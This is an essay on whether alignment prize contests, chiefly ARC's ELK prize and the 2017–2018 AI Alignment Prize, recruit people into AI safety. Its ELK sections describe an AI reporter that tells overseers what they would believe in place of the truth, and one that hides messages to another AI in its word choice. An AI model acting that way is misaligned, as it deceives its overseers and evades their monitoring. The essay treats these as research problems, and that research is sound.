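# Alignment prize competitions as a way of recruiting people into AI safety

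## How a prize contest can bring people into AI safety

An alignment prize is a contest that pays for the best submissions on a stated problem in making AI systems do what people intend. Organisations and private individuals have run such contests since 2017. Some organisers mainly wanted answers, some mainly wanted to find people who might make a career of this research, and several hoped for both. Most of the problems they set are still open. The contests may still have worked as recruitment, which depends on what the entrants did afterwards and why.

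### Alignment research and who pays for it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part of it that deals with those systems' goals. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), two contributors to the online forum LessWrong who announced the earliest of these contests, described alignment as ensuring that future AI smarter than humans will have goals in line with humanity's. They included philosophical and strategic work as well as technical work. Researchers now also apply the term to the behaviour of present-day systems.

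Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) illustrates the difficulty by retelling a thought experiment for a general audience. An AI operates the traps and sensors of a vault with a diamond in it. Its developers watch the vault through a camera, ask the AI whether the diamond is safe, and reward the answers that look right to them. When the developers understand everything that is going on, the AI earns the same reward for telling the truth as for saying what a person watching the camera feed would believe. These two habits lead to different answers when a robber, or the AI itself, has tampered with the camera, and in those cases the developers cannot tell which habit they have trained. Finding a training method that reliably favours telling the truth is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

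Public benchmarks exist for other alignment problems, such as how often a model deceives or flatters its users. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, one at a time. The best of the agents' methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues class ELK, by contrast, as a task that is hard to supervise, because no objective test shows whether a fix has worked. Most of the prize contests posed problems more like ELK than like the benchmarked failures, so the judges had to read the entries and form an opinion.

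AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people to do alignment research, as do university groups, government testing institutes and a number of non-profits. Philanthropic funders also pay for grants and fellowships. The field is small. Organisations devoted to AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, about half of them in policy and other non-technical work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, had only two researchers when it advertised for one or two more in early 2022. At that scale, a contest that finds one good researcher makes a noticeable difference.

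### The contests

A salary or a grant pays people before the work exists, on the strength of a CV or a plan. A prize pays afterwards, and usually almost anyone may try. An entrant, in what follows, is anyone who submitted to a contest, whether or not they won. Four contests supply most of the evidence:

- The AI Alignment Prize (2017 to 2018), which Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran with money from Paul Christiano, later ARC's founder, paid for new published work on any side of alignment.
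- ARC's ELK prize (2022) paid for proposals on how to train an AI to report what it knows.
- The AI Alignment Awards (2022 to 2023) paid for ideas on goal misgeneralization, where an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, and on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off.
- The AI Worldviews Contest (2023), from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for essays on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

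The last of these stretches the definition, since it asked more for forecasts and arguments about risk than for ways to make a system behave, but it is still a useful comparison. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays that would influence the funder's views, and the funder did not mention recruiting when it later described its goal. If the winners moved into safety work about as often as the winners of contests meant to find talent, the intention to recruit probably made little difference in those other contests.

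Some prizes fall outside the definition because they involve no contest. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, gave money for research that people had already finished, and chose researchers who had not yet "made it" over famous names. Such an award may well help somebody stay in the field, but it is a poor way to recruit people from outside it, because they have no finished work to reward.

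### Four routes from a contest to a career

A contest can lead people to a career in AI safety by attracting them to the field, training them, screening them, or giving them a credential and money if they win. More than one of these may apply to the same person. The examples below use invented people.

Attraction means that the prize draws someone to the subject. Suppose Inês, a physics student, has never heard of alignment. A friend forwards her a notice offering a large sum for solving a puzzle about switching off machines. She reads the background papers out of curiosity, and two years later she applies for a PhD on the topic. The AI Alignment Awards openly aimed for this effect. In their announcement, they called people who had never done alignment research the "main target audience" and asked readers to forward it to student mailing lists and to friends who were good at puzzles. In *Up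 to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, Akash Wasil went further and offered money for ways of framing the problem that a bright high-school student could follow, for what he called a "talent search contest". Forwarding matters because both notices appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already knew about alignment. Attraction is also the hardest route to observe, because someone like Inês, who never submitted anything, would not appear on any list of entrants.

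People learn about AI safety while working on an entry. Tomasz, a web developer, spends three weekends on a proposal and loses, but he can now follow papers that used to baffle him, and the next year he gets into a research fellowship. Karnofsky expected most people who tried the ELK problem to spend more than half their time just trying to understand the rules, and he thought most of the value came from the naive questions he asked along the way. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* likewise named helping people to understand the problem as a major purpose. One entrant, commenting under ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, had hit a lot of dead ends but had picked up some basics of modern machine learning. Another told the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards that the contest had forced them to read more about how complex the problem is. Both entrants chose to comment, and neither mentions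 a job. The ELK entrant also wondered whether the dead ends were a sign of how well they suited the field, and some people will learn from working on an entry, without much effort, that the work does not suit them.

A prize contest lets its organiser screen potential recruits. Each entry is a work sample, a piece of the actual work that an employer can use to judge whether someone can do the job. Suppose Ruth, an actuary with no publications, submits a proposal that fails but raises an objection the judges had not thought of, so they invite her for a trial week. The clearest real case is a prize from ALTER, a small research non-profit, for contributions to its own mathematical research programme. The organiser called making hires the "foremost reason" for the prize and said that winners might get a research post. Contestants could expect comments on a well-written proposal but were not promised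 mentorship, partly because ALTER wanted people who could work with little guidance.

A contest can identify capable people even when their entries are unlikely to work. John Wentworth, a judge for the AI Alignment Awards, wrote of one winning submission that the proposal "isn't particularly promising" but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. This is a judgement about the author as much as the idea, so it depends on the author having done the thinking. In its newest contest, ARC (2026) seeks better algorithms for estimating the average output of a randomly initialised neural network. It encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like and does not require them to understand the resulting code. That is no problem for an organiser who only wants a good algorithm, but one who wants to hire has to work out how much of the entry came from the person.

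A win can also help as a credential or as money. Dele, a philosophy graduate, wins enough to cover four months' rent, spends those months on PhD applications, and puts the prize at the top of each. The credential helps only if the person reading the application has heard of the prize and respects it. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of their final winners, one of the organisers conceded that the prize had been fairly small in both money and prestige. It did carry some weight, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, publicised a win by Alex Turner, and the headline of CHAI (2019) called him a former intern of the group. But the internship came before that win, so this credential went to someone who already had a connection to the field.

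### Who counts as a recruit

Turner's case shows why terms need to be defined before counting the people a contest brings into AI safety. A newcomer is an entrant who had no paid post, grant, fellowship or PhD place in AI safety when they entered. A safety position is a job, fellowship, research grant or PhD place whose stated subject is AI safety or alignment.

A contest winner might be a machine-learning engineer whose job is to make an AI lab's models run faster and who reads alignment papers at night. She is a newcomer under the definition above because nobody pays her to work on safety. She would not be one if the word meant only people new to the subject, or only people from outside the AI industry.

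The choice of definition can greatly change the result. Suppose a contest has ten winners: four who already hold safety positions, three engineers like her, and three people who had not heard of alignment before they saw the notice. Within a year, all three engineers transfer to safety teams and one of the three outsiders starts a PhD on alignment. The share of newcomers who have taken safety positions is then four out of six if the engineers count as newcomers, and one out of three if they do not.

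The broad definition is more practical, because a CV or staff page usually shows whether a person held a safety post on a given date. No public record shows what they were reading in their own time. The broad definition is also close to the AI Alignment Awards' target group, people who "haven't been doing alignment research". However, it includes people who were about to move into safety anyway, so it tends to overstate a contest's effect.

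A count of newcomers who took safety positions is therefore only a start. An additional recruit took a safety position and would not have done so without the contest. Inês is one if she would otherwise have gone into banking. An accelerated recruit would have entered the field anyway, but the contest led them to enter sooner or in a better post, as with Tomasz if he would otherwise have joined the same fellowship a year later. The engineer is neither if her transfer was already agreed when she entered the contest.

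A prize can produce additional work without bringing additional people into the field. Scott Garrabrant thanked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for getting him to write a post he had been putting off, so the prize may deserve credit for that post. But it did not recruit him, because he was already a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations.

Other ways into AI safety have multiplied since 2017. Anthropic (2026), for example, now offers paid residencies of six weeks to six months to professors, founders and senior engineers who want to move into safety work. Residents get a mentor and don't need a machine-learning background. A capable outsider who enters a contest today has more chances to join the field another way than an entrant to the first AI Alignment Prize had, so it is harder for a contest to recruit someone who wouldn't have joined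 otherwise.

### Two views of what prizes do

Supporters of recruiting through prizes argue that able outsiders often rule themselves out of ordinary hiring, a worry Karnofsky reported from ARC. They say an open contest gets these people to try the work where an organiser can see it. The field keeps benefiting from the people a contest finds, even if nobody solves the prize problem.

Sceptics reply that most winners are already in the field or well on their way into it, so the money rewards work they would have done anyway. One reader made this argument to Mowshowitz and Slepnev when the AI Alignment Prize closed. On this view, beginners need gradual rewards and teaching more than a small chance of a large sum.

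The two sides disagree first about who wins. If nearly all the winners already had jobs in AI safety when they entered the contest, the prize money recruited almost nobody, though some losing entrants may still have joined the field through training or screening. The two sides also make different predictions about the winners' later careers, which can mostly be checked against public records. It is much harder to establish whether the winners would have joined the field anyway, because that requires either comparing them with similar people who never entered the contest or relying on their own accounts of what changed their minds.

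They also disagree about how much an entry reveals. If a strong entry is good evidence of research ability, a contest helps employers choose between candidates, even those who would have applied anyway. A contest also takes prize money and the time of judges and entrants. It might bring in additional recruits and still not be worthwhile if a course or a fellowship could have produced them with less money and time.

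## The case for prizes as a way of finding people

The ELK contest, which ARC ran in January and February 2022, is the best example in favor of recruiting through prizes. ARC was hiring when the contest opened, and the task closely resembled the daily work of ARC's researchers.

### The ELK game

The contest grew out of ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long technical report from December 2021 that uses the diamond in the vault as its running example. The AI in the vault has two parts. The predictor works out what will happen, so its internal state contains the fact that a thief has taped a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The reporter uses that state to answer people's questions. ARC calls the reporter a "direct translator" if it puts the contents of that state into words, and a "human simulator" if it gives whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe. Both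 get the same score in training, and the task is to find a method that reliably produces the translator.

ARC's researchers look for a training strategy by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker tries to describe a possible world, however unlikely, in which it would produce the human simulator. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to repair the strategy or give it up. One coherent counterexample is enough, because ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, liked this rule because it let the researchers consider and reject many ideas quickly, in a field where people can easily spend years on work that only looks like progress.

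*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a blog post for general readers, follows several rounds of the game. In one, the builder proposes penalising complicated reporters. This should favour a translator, which only has to look up where the predictor stores the diamond's position, over a simulator, which has to model a whole human mind. The breaker replies with a predictor that represents the world atom by atom. A translator would then have to collect the entries for every atom in the diamond. That might be more complicated than simulating a person, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator.

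Entrants to the contest took the builder's side. ARC's rules listed nine features that a hard case might have, such as tampering so thorough that no later check could expose it. An entry would earn $5,000 if it coped with all nine, so that the judges had to come up with something new to break it, even if it did not solve ELK. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered sums in between for promising ideas it had already considered, for new counterexamples and for entries that clarified some part of the problem.

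One of the winning strategies in ARC's *ELK prize results* came from Sam Marks, who had received the largest award of the first round. It penalises reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The robber tries this repeatedly, raising the screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and a viewer notices nothing. Very little in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting "not" barely alters such a state but can reverse the facts it describes, so an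 honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

ARC had already published a counterexample that defeated some of the entries, but the best of these could still earn an honourable mention. Several people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture. But a dishonest reporter can earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the picture.

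### How the contest worked as a recruiting tool

In the week the contest opened, Karnofsky wrote that it existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires" for ARC. ARC's two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, were already looking for colleagues, and their job advertisement listed 3 January 2022 as the start of interviews. ARC also invited undergraduates, graduate students and people considering a career change to apply for one- to three-month internships paying $15,000 a month.

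ARC sought much the same thing through the advertisement and the contest. It told readers of the advertisement to apply, above all, if they felt excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the ELK report. Ideas for ELK would count in an applicant's favour "even if they don't work". Applicants needed no research background, and any they had could be in another field. After the interviews, they did a paid, day-long work sample. Anyone could submit a similar work sample to the contest without a CV or an interview.

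ARC worried that able people were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience and fluency they needed. Karnofsky thought that a general technical background was probably very important for doing well, but that a background in alignment was not. He therefore hoped to reach people such as mathematicians and programmers who assumed that alignment research was not for them.

Some of Karnofsky's readers were such people. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years of experience commented under his post that two hours of reading had been enough to produce two strategies. The engineer suspected that ideas which came so easily must rest on a misunderstanding, and did not want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Another reader replied that ARC would surely want to see them, and someone from ARC confirmed it. A software engineer with about 15 years' experience and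 hardly any machine learning was encouraged by how much of the report they could follow, and planned to take a day off to work on it. Another commenter felt for the first time that they might be able to contribute to the alignment problem, but wondered whether their trouble with the technical examples meant that they were a poor fit. These comments show that ARC had reason for its worry and that a contest could bring this sort of person into a conversation with a possible employer, though they don't show that any of the commenters had talent for the work.

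ARC made that conversation easy to start. Its rules had a section headed "Ask dumb questions!", and it promised to try to answer every request for clarification and to tell people whether their rough outlines were likely to qualify. ARC's announcement on LessWrong drew over a hundred comments, many of which began with an apology for a naive or stupid question. The first version of the rules, however, set no firm deadline. ARC planned to evaluate entries until the end of January but said it might stop sooner. One reader with other commitments replied that this made them much more hesitant to try, since they might put in the hours and find the contest closed. ARC later settled on 15 February. People who have to fit an entry around a full-time job elsewhere need to know the deadline, and they were among those ARC most wanted to reach.

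The clearest sign that ARC wanted to recruit people is that it paid for ideas it already had. These entries gave it no new answers, but they could show that a stranger had independently reached an idea that professionals also thought worth pursuing.

Karnofsky's case went beyond hiring. He believed that theoretical work like ARC's was a bottleneck for much of the field. Plenty of money and talent seemed to be available, but there was little to do with them while nobody knew how hard alignment would be or what research would make it easier. He also thought that funders and recruiters would judge the field better if they had tried some of the research themselves. ELK suited that purpose because the subject was too new to have a large literature, and because entrants had to make only one move in a game, with worked examples of earlier moves to copy. He warned that the report was dense and that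 nearly everyone would find the exercise slow, difficult and possibly frustrating.

Karnofsky, who has next to no formal technical education, tried the contest himself. He spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and his proposals would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. This is some evidence that the contest was accessible to people without the usual training, but it is weak evidence about outsiders because he had already spent a lot of time discussing AI risk with Christiano.

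### What ARC received

By 14 January, ARC had 30 proposals from 25 people, and it awarded $70,000 for the best of them while the contest was still open. Another 167 proposals arrived over the following month, making 197 in all. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the best kind of entry. A little over a quarter of the proposals earned something, which gave ARC a long shortlist for the one or two researchers it wanted.

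The contest did less well as a search for answers. ARC received more and better entries than it had expected, including some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and its summary gave a counterexample to every prizewinning strategy it listed. ARC also said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It credited fifteen individuals and a team of three with versions of a single strategy, and listed no more than six names for any other winning strategy.

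In the popular strategy, the reporter is rewarded when its answers help a second AI do some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. The idea was that true answers would help most. ARC first objected that the reporter could give false answers while hiding a message to the second AI in its choice of words. Entries with no defence against this got an honourable mention at most. Some entrants blocked it, for instance by allowing only very short answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. To defeat these versions, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in answers about facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC counted that as a new assumption and paid a prize.

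Sixteen attempts at the same idea are more useful to someone hiring than to someone buying answers, because a recruiter can compare them and see who noticed the hidden messages and who found a way to stop them. But the similarity makes each entry slightly weaker evidence of originality, since everyone had read the same report with the same worked examples, and some ideas may have been the obvious next step. ARC also conceded that its standards had shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

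### Recruits as a separate return on the prize

ELK stayed open after the contest. Supporters can accept this and still call the contest a success, by an argument that does not depend on progress on the question:

1. A contest can find able people whom other channels miss.
2. Those people stay in the field.
3. Their later work is valuable whatever its subject.
4. So a prize can succeed even though its question stays open.

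Supporters conclude only that a prize contest can succeed in finding people. Whether a particular contest did so depends on how many people it found and what they went on to do.

The claim that contests find people whom other channels miss is harder to show than it looks, because in early 2022 ARC's ordinary hiring round was open to nearly everyone who could enter the contest. Applying was also less work, since the application was a short form and a serious contest entry could easily take 20 hours or more. But the contest let people find out in private whether they could do the work before they told an employer that they could. Someone like the hesitant machine-learning engineer might never apply for a job as a "researcher" but could be tempted by a puzzle. The contest adds a person to the field only if they would enter it and either would not have applied for a job or would have been rejected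 for lack of a track record.

ARC's later hiring suggests that it did not consider a contest essential. In June 2023, it screened applicants for theoretical research positions with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Today, most of its team start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. Both methods let ARC see how a person works, and it can learn far more in ten weeks than from one proposal. But they assess only people who have decided to apply. ARC's needs had also changed. By 2023, it was looking more for people with a strong theoretical background, who may be easier to find through universities than talented amateurs are.

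The later careers of the ELK winners are the best evidence on whether people found through a contest stay in the field. One prizewinner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. By June 2023 ARC's permanent theory team had grown from two people to three, and the third was Jacob Hilton, a winner from the first round. One hire was within the range ARC had hoped for, but the contest may not have been the reason he joined. ARC also took interns in 2022, the year of the contest, including a researcher who wrote about ARC's progress in 2025. When an organisation recruits in several ways at once, it can be hard to tell whether someone who came through one would otherwise have come through another.

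The premise that later work on any subject is valuable is too broad, because someone who learns about AI through a safety contest could go on to make AI systems more capable without making them safer. Supporters should limit the claim to work in AI safety, though even that claim faces a serious objection.

Some funders offer a prize because they think a particular question is neglected. Suppose a funder believes that ELK is crucial and sees only two people working on it full-time. The funder pays for a contest, and ten able people enter the field through it. All ten then take jobs measuring how often chatbots flatter their users, so ELK still has only two full-time researchers. If the funder wanted to move effort to ELK, the prize has failed, and a general course on AI safety might have brought in the same ten people.

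The usual reply is that research skill transfers. A person who has learned to propose a safeguard, imagine how it could fail and repair it can do the same with another safeguard. The funder may also have misjudged which question was neglected, and a researcher who knows the field is better placed to notice this and move to something more useful. ARC's history supports this reply, since a recruit who joined in 2022 and stayed would have had to change subject along with the organisation. By mid-2023 ARC had spent about a year on one approach to ELK, an attempt to formalise the kind of rough, revisable reasoning that could explain how a neural network behaves. Its researchers were running into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. ARC describes its 2026 contest on random networks as a first step towards finding unusual situations in which a highly intelligent system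 would undermine human control.

The strength of the reply depends on how well recruits' abilities transfer to other subjects. Twenty or thirty hours on an entry cannot teach anyone very much, so most of what a recruit takes to the next subject is ability they already had. The reply is therefore stronger when the contest works by attracting or screening people than when it works by training them. Inventing counterexamples is good preparation for other theoretical research and for criticising other people's safety plans, but it helps less with running large training experiments, where much of the skill is engineering.

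Transfer is also of little use to an organiser who wants one question answered. ALTER wanted to hire the winners of its $50,000 prize to continue its own research programme. A winner who did good work on something else would have been a loss to ALTER, even if the field benefited. Karnofsky's position was in between. He wanted more people to understand alignment, but he valued ELK because he thought this kind of theoretical research was the bottleneck. By that reasoning, an ELK entrant who moves to a crowded area of experimental work is a smaller success than one who stays with theory.

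Recruits may also add less than they seem to. If there are more good applicants than jobs, a recruit who takes a job in a popular area displaces someone else, and the field gains only the difference between their contributions. It gains more when employers cannot fill their jobs, or when the recruit can define new lines of research that others can join. In 2022 Karnofsky thought such lines of research were what the field lacked. Supporters therefore have another reason to care what their recruits work on, and "valuable whatever its subject" is true, at best, of recruits on average.

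These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it. A funder who cares about AI safety in general can reasonably count a recruit who changes subject as a partial gain, the size of which depends on where the recruit goes. A funder who wanted a neglected question answered should count only the recruits who stay with it or return to it later.

A prize competition that does not solve its research problem can still find recruits, but only if its rules reward good unsuccessful attempts. ARC paid for such attempts, so it could identify promising people while making little progress on ELK. ALTER planned to award its main prize only if an entry made a substantial contribution to the mathematics and scored at least 12 out of 16 from a panel of judges. If no entry met that standard, there would be no winner to consider for a post.

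The features that made ELK good for finding people may have made it a poor choice for a prize meant to get the problem solved. Newcomers could start quickly because the subject was young and the problem loosely defined, and ARC acknowledged that the rules of its game were not fully precise. In 2023, ARC identified some of its purely mathematical problems as suited to prizes, describing them as unusually difficult, self-contained and well posed. A judge can check answers to such problems, but they are likely to put off the unsure outsiders whom ARC had hoped to attract in 2022.

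### Naming the aim before the results

An organiser whose question remains unanswered can nearly always say that the real purpose was to find people, because almost any contest with a few dozen entrants will include somebody who later does well. That claim deserves little weight if the organiser makes it only after disappointing answers.

ARC's contest passes this test fairly well. Karnofsky named hiring as the main purpose when the contest had just begun, before anyone knew what the entries would be like. Even earlier, in December 2021, ARC ended its short introduction to the ELK report by telling readers who were excited about the research that it was hiring. The original rules also provided for paying for ideas ARC already had.

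The record is less clear than Karnofsky's sentence suggests. The statement about hiring came from a board member, and the contest rules did not mention jobs. In the rules, ARC described a major purpose as supporting people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing". That aim is compatible with hiring but broader, and somebody who read only the rules would have thought the contest was educational. ARC also wanted answers. It thought that many people could help solve ELK because it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies, and it is unlikely to have offered $50,000 for a new idea without hoping to get one. The contest produced disappointingly few new ideas, which counts against it even if its main purpose was to find people.

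In 2026 ARC described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda" than its new one. The January 2022 rules also emphasised learning, which supports a description that sceptics would otherwise distrust because ARC gave it four years later.

An aim stated in advance is still not much of a test unless the contest can fail it. Neither Karnofsky nor ARC said how many people the contest should find. The closest thing to a target was ARC's hope of hiring one or two researchers that year. A stricter standard would count only people who would not have entered the field without the contest. The whole $274,000 could have gone to capable people without recruiting anyone in that sense.

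## The case that prizes pay people already in the field

Sceptics can point to the AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest where something similar seems to have happened. It ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018, and most of the winners whose affiliations the organisers published already worked at research institutions.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize with $5,000 of Paul Christiano's money "to encourage more and better work" on alignment. They did not mention recruiting, and a prize for better work can succeed by paying established researchers. But by the end Slepnev had come to think the money should go towards bringing in new people, and by that measure the prize did badly.

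### Four rounds and fourteen winners

| Round | Closing date | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

These sums come to $60,000, but *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, LessWrong's index page for posts about the contest, lists the same four figures with a total of $50,000. The organisers' announcements confirm the amounts for the first, second and fourth rounds, which add up to $50,000, so the page's total may leave out the third.

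Entries fell by three quarters while the odds of winning improved. The organisers paid out about $375 per entry in the first round and $2,000 in the last. Entrants couldn't know these figures in advance, but they could see the results of the previous round. One reader argued that entries would level off because fewer rivals would give each entrant a better chance, and the small drop from 12 to 10 suggests this may have begun to happen. Slepnev expected the decline to continue. He thought that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, that prestige was the stronger motive, and that the prize would lose prestige as entries fell.

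The organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, gave each winner's affiliation for the first two rounds. The first-round winners were two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two from the Foundational Research Institute, another small research group, and two people with no affiliation. The top award in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University; Everitt was also at DeepMind. The other second-round winners were Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the same two MIRI researchers, and one more unaffiliated person. Seven of the ten people who won in these rounds therefore had an affiliation. The other three, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, received $5,000 of the $30,000 in prize money.

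Across the four rounds, 14 people shared the 17 awards. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, the two from MIRI, each won in three rounds. *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as its first condition for a useful prize that the winner should be hard to predict, since otherwise a funder can pay the obvious candidate in advance. Garrabrant was a fairly obvious candidate by the end of 2018.

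Some of the unaffiliated winners also had ties to the field. Mennen had one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme for people interested in AI safety research. In its newsletter, MIRI listed his winning posts among recent work on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where alignment researchers discussed technical problems. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report names an Alex Zhu, very probably the same person as the winner, as a fund manager who recommended money for independent AI safety research. Both men may still have counted as newcomers when they entered, but a prize does much less to recruit someone who has already been through a training programme.

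### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Most of the sceptical case comes from the comments on the post in which Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the last winners and closed the prize. One commenter went through the awards and concluded that every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention while writing. The commenter, who worked on the LessWrong website, had not entered because an entry good enough to win seemed likely to take about a month.

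This claim is as much about free time as about profession, since it would cover someone living on savings who had never met an alignment researcher. It is still a strong objection to using the prize for recruitment, because outsiders with demanding jobs cannot easily set aside a month for the chance of a few thousand dollars. The commenter suggested smaller awards for good attempts that failed, much like ARC's later honourable mentions.

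One reader lost interest after the first round, complaining that the winners "would have done their work anyway". This reader had wanted the prize to prompt new research, but the organisers seemed to be paying for the best research of the previous few months.

When Everitt and Hutter won the second round with a 67-page paper on how learning agents can end up with the wrong goals, one reader saw little point in rewarding work that was in progress before the round began. Someone writing as the prize's funder, so presumably Christiano, disagreed. He wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money, and said that refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would only mean keeping money that could have gone to a researcher. He added that judges would find it very hard to tell what a prize had caused, and that every winner would have a reason to make the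 work look dependent on the prize. When Slepnev asked how to word a rule on this, the first reader preferred not to have an explicit one, because people would learn to game it.

Christiano's argument is a good defence of prizes as a way of paying researchers, but it largely concedes the sceptics' point about recruitment, because a funder who chooses not to ask whether the money changed anything cannot later count the winners as recruits. A commenter in the final discussion proposed two prizes to serve both purposes. One would be for prestige and would go to the best work, whoever did it. The other would run continuously for people who could not otherwise get funding. The organisers would subtract any salary or grant the winner had already received for the same work, so a salaried researcher would collect little or nothing.

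The claim that the winning work would have happened anyway is too strong. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay on her "learning-theoretic research agenda", or would have written it much later. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, but an essay seemed to suit this contest. In hindsight, she thought the essay was worth the time whether or not she had won. Garrabrant credited the prize with getting him to write a post he had been putting off and to write in public at all, and other posts followed.

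ALTER's later prize was meant to advance the learning-theoretic agenda that Kosoy's essay set out. Paying an established researcher can thus help recruitment indirectly, by getting her to write down a programme that newcomers can join. But Kosoy, like Garrabrant, was at MIRI before she won anything, so her own prize did not recruit her.

### Alex Turner

Turner looks like the exception. When a commenter found no outsiders among the winners, Turner replied that during the third round he had been finishing coursework and researching molecule design, and had worked on his winning idea in his spare time. He has since had a long career in alignment, so if the prize recruited him, he would be one clear success.

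His own account of how he changed fields, *Swimming Upstream* (2018), makes that unlikely. In January 2018 he was in the second year of a computer science PhD. He had just finished a long series of online essays about rationality and was curious about AI safety, but he assumed he would need years of study before he could contribute. Then he came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Applicants had to propose a piece of research, and he had not yet read any results in the field. He doubted he could compete that year but decided to apply to learn what he should work on.

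Turner opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper from 2016, and started on the problem he found most interesting, which was how to stop an AI from causing damage that its instructions don't mention. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Turner's answer, which he called whitelisting, was to penalise every kind of change except those on an approved list. The list would include moving a box but not breaking a vase. The core idea came to him within an hour. He distrusted anything that had come so easily, so he wrote code to test it and looked for ways it could fail. The results supported the idea.

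Whitelisting became his proposal to CHAI and, in extended form, his final project for a statistics course. For a few months he thought about it on walks and in dull classes, perhaps five to ten hours a week. During those months he attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, asked him why he was working on molecules if he cared about AI safety, and he credits that question with changing his career. CHAI accepted him soon afterwards.

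Turner's PhD adviser did not share his view of the risk. To switch subjects, Turner had to leave a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer, and he worried he might have to abandon the degree. He asked safety researchers around the world for advice, then found a new adviser who would let him switch. He later recalled thinking he would rather be expelled than miss the internship.

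When he wrote *Swimming Upstream*, he had already arranged the internship and the new adviser, but he was still planning only to publish whitelisting on LessWrong. He entered it for the prize later, so he hardly counts as a newcomer to AI safety. He doesn't mention the prize in the account. He was recruited by the essays, Salamon's question, and an internship application that required a research idea from people with no record in the field. The application resembled a contest in which the prize was a summer of supervised research.

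The prize may still have helped Turner once he was in the field. Its rules required entrants to publish their work, and publication brought criticism. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, objected that an AI of this kind might be "clingy", trying to stop other people from changing anything as well. Turner expected the problem to take all summer, but he solved it after about five hours of thought, spent another eight writing up the answer, and entered that too. But he had intended to publish whitelisting in any case, so Demski might well have raised the objection without a contest.

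Turner shared first place in the fourth round and received $7,500. His entry proposed a new measure of an AI's impact, which penalised changes in the AI's ability to achieve a range of other, randomly chosen goals rather than changes to the world. Two months after the results, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 so that he could spend less time as a teaching assistant and more on alignment. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, gave reasons other than the prize, though it could have served as a credential. He admired how Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, tackled important problems before mastering all the background, and asked for criticism early. Habryka doubted that impact measures would prove useful and relied on other researchers who thought well of them.

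Habryka knew about the prize, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev had thanked him and a colleague at LessWrong for helping with it. He didn't mention the prize, which suggests that Turner's published work mattered a good deal to the decision but that its winning a prize mattered little. Some of the researchers he consulted may still have noticed Turner through the contest.

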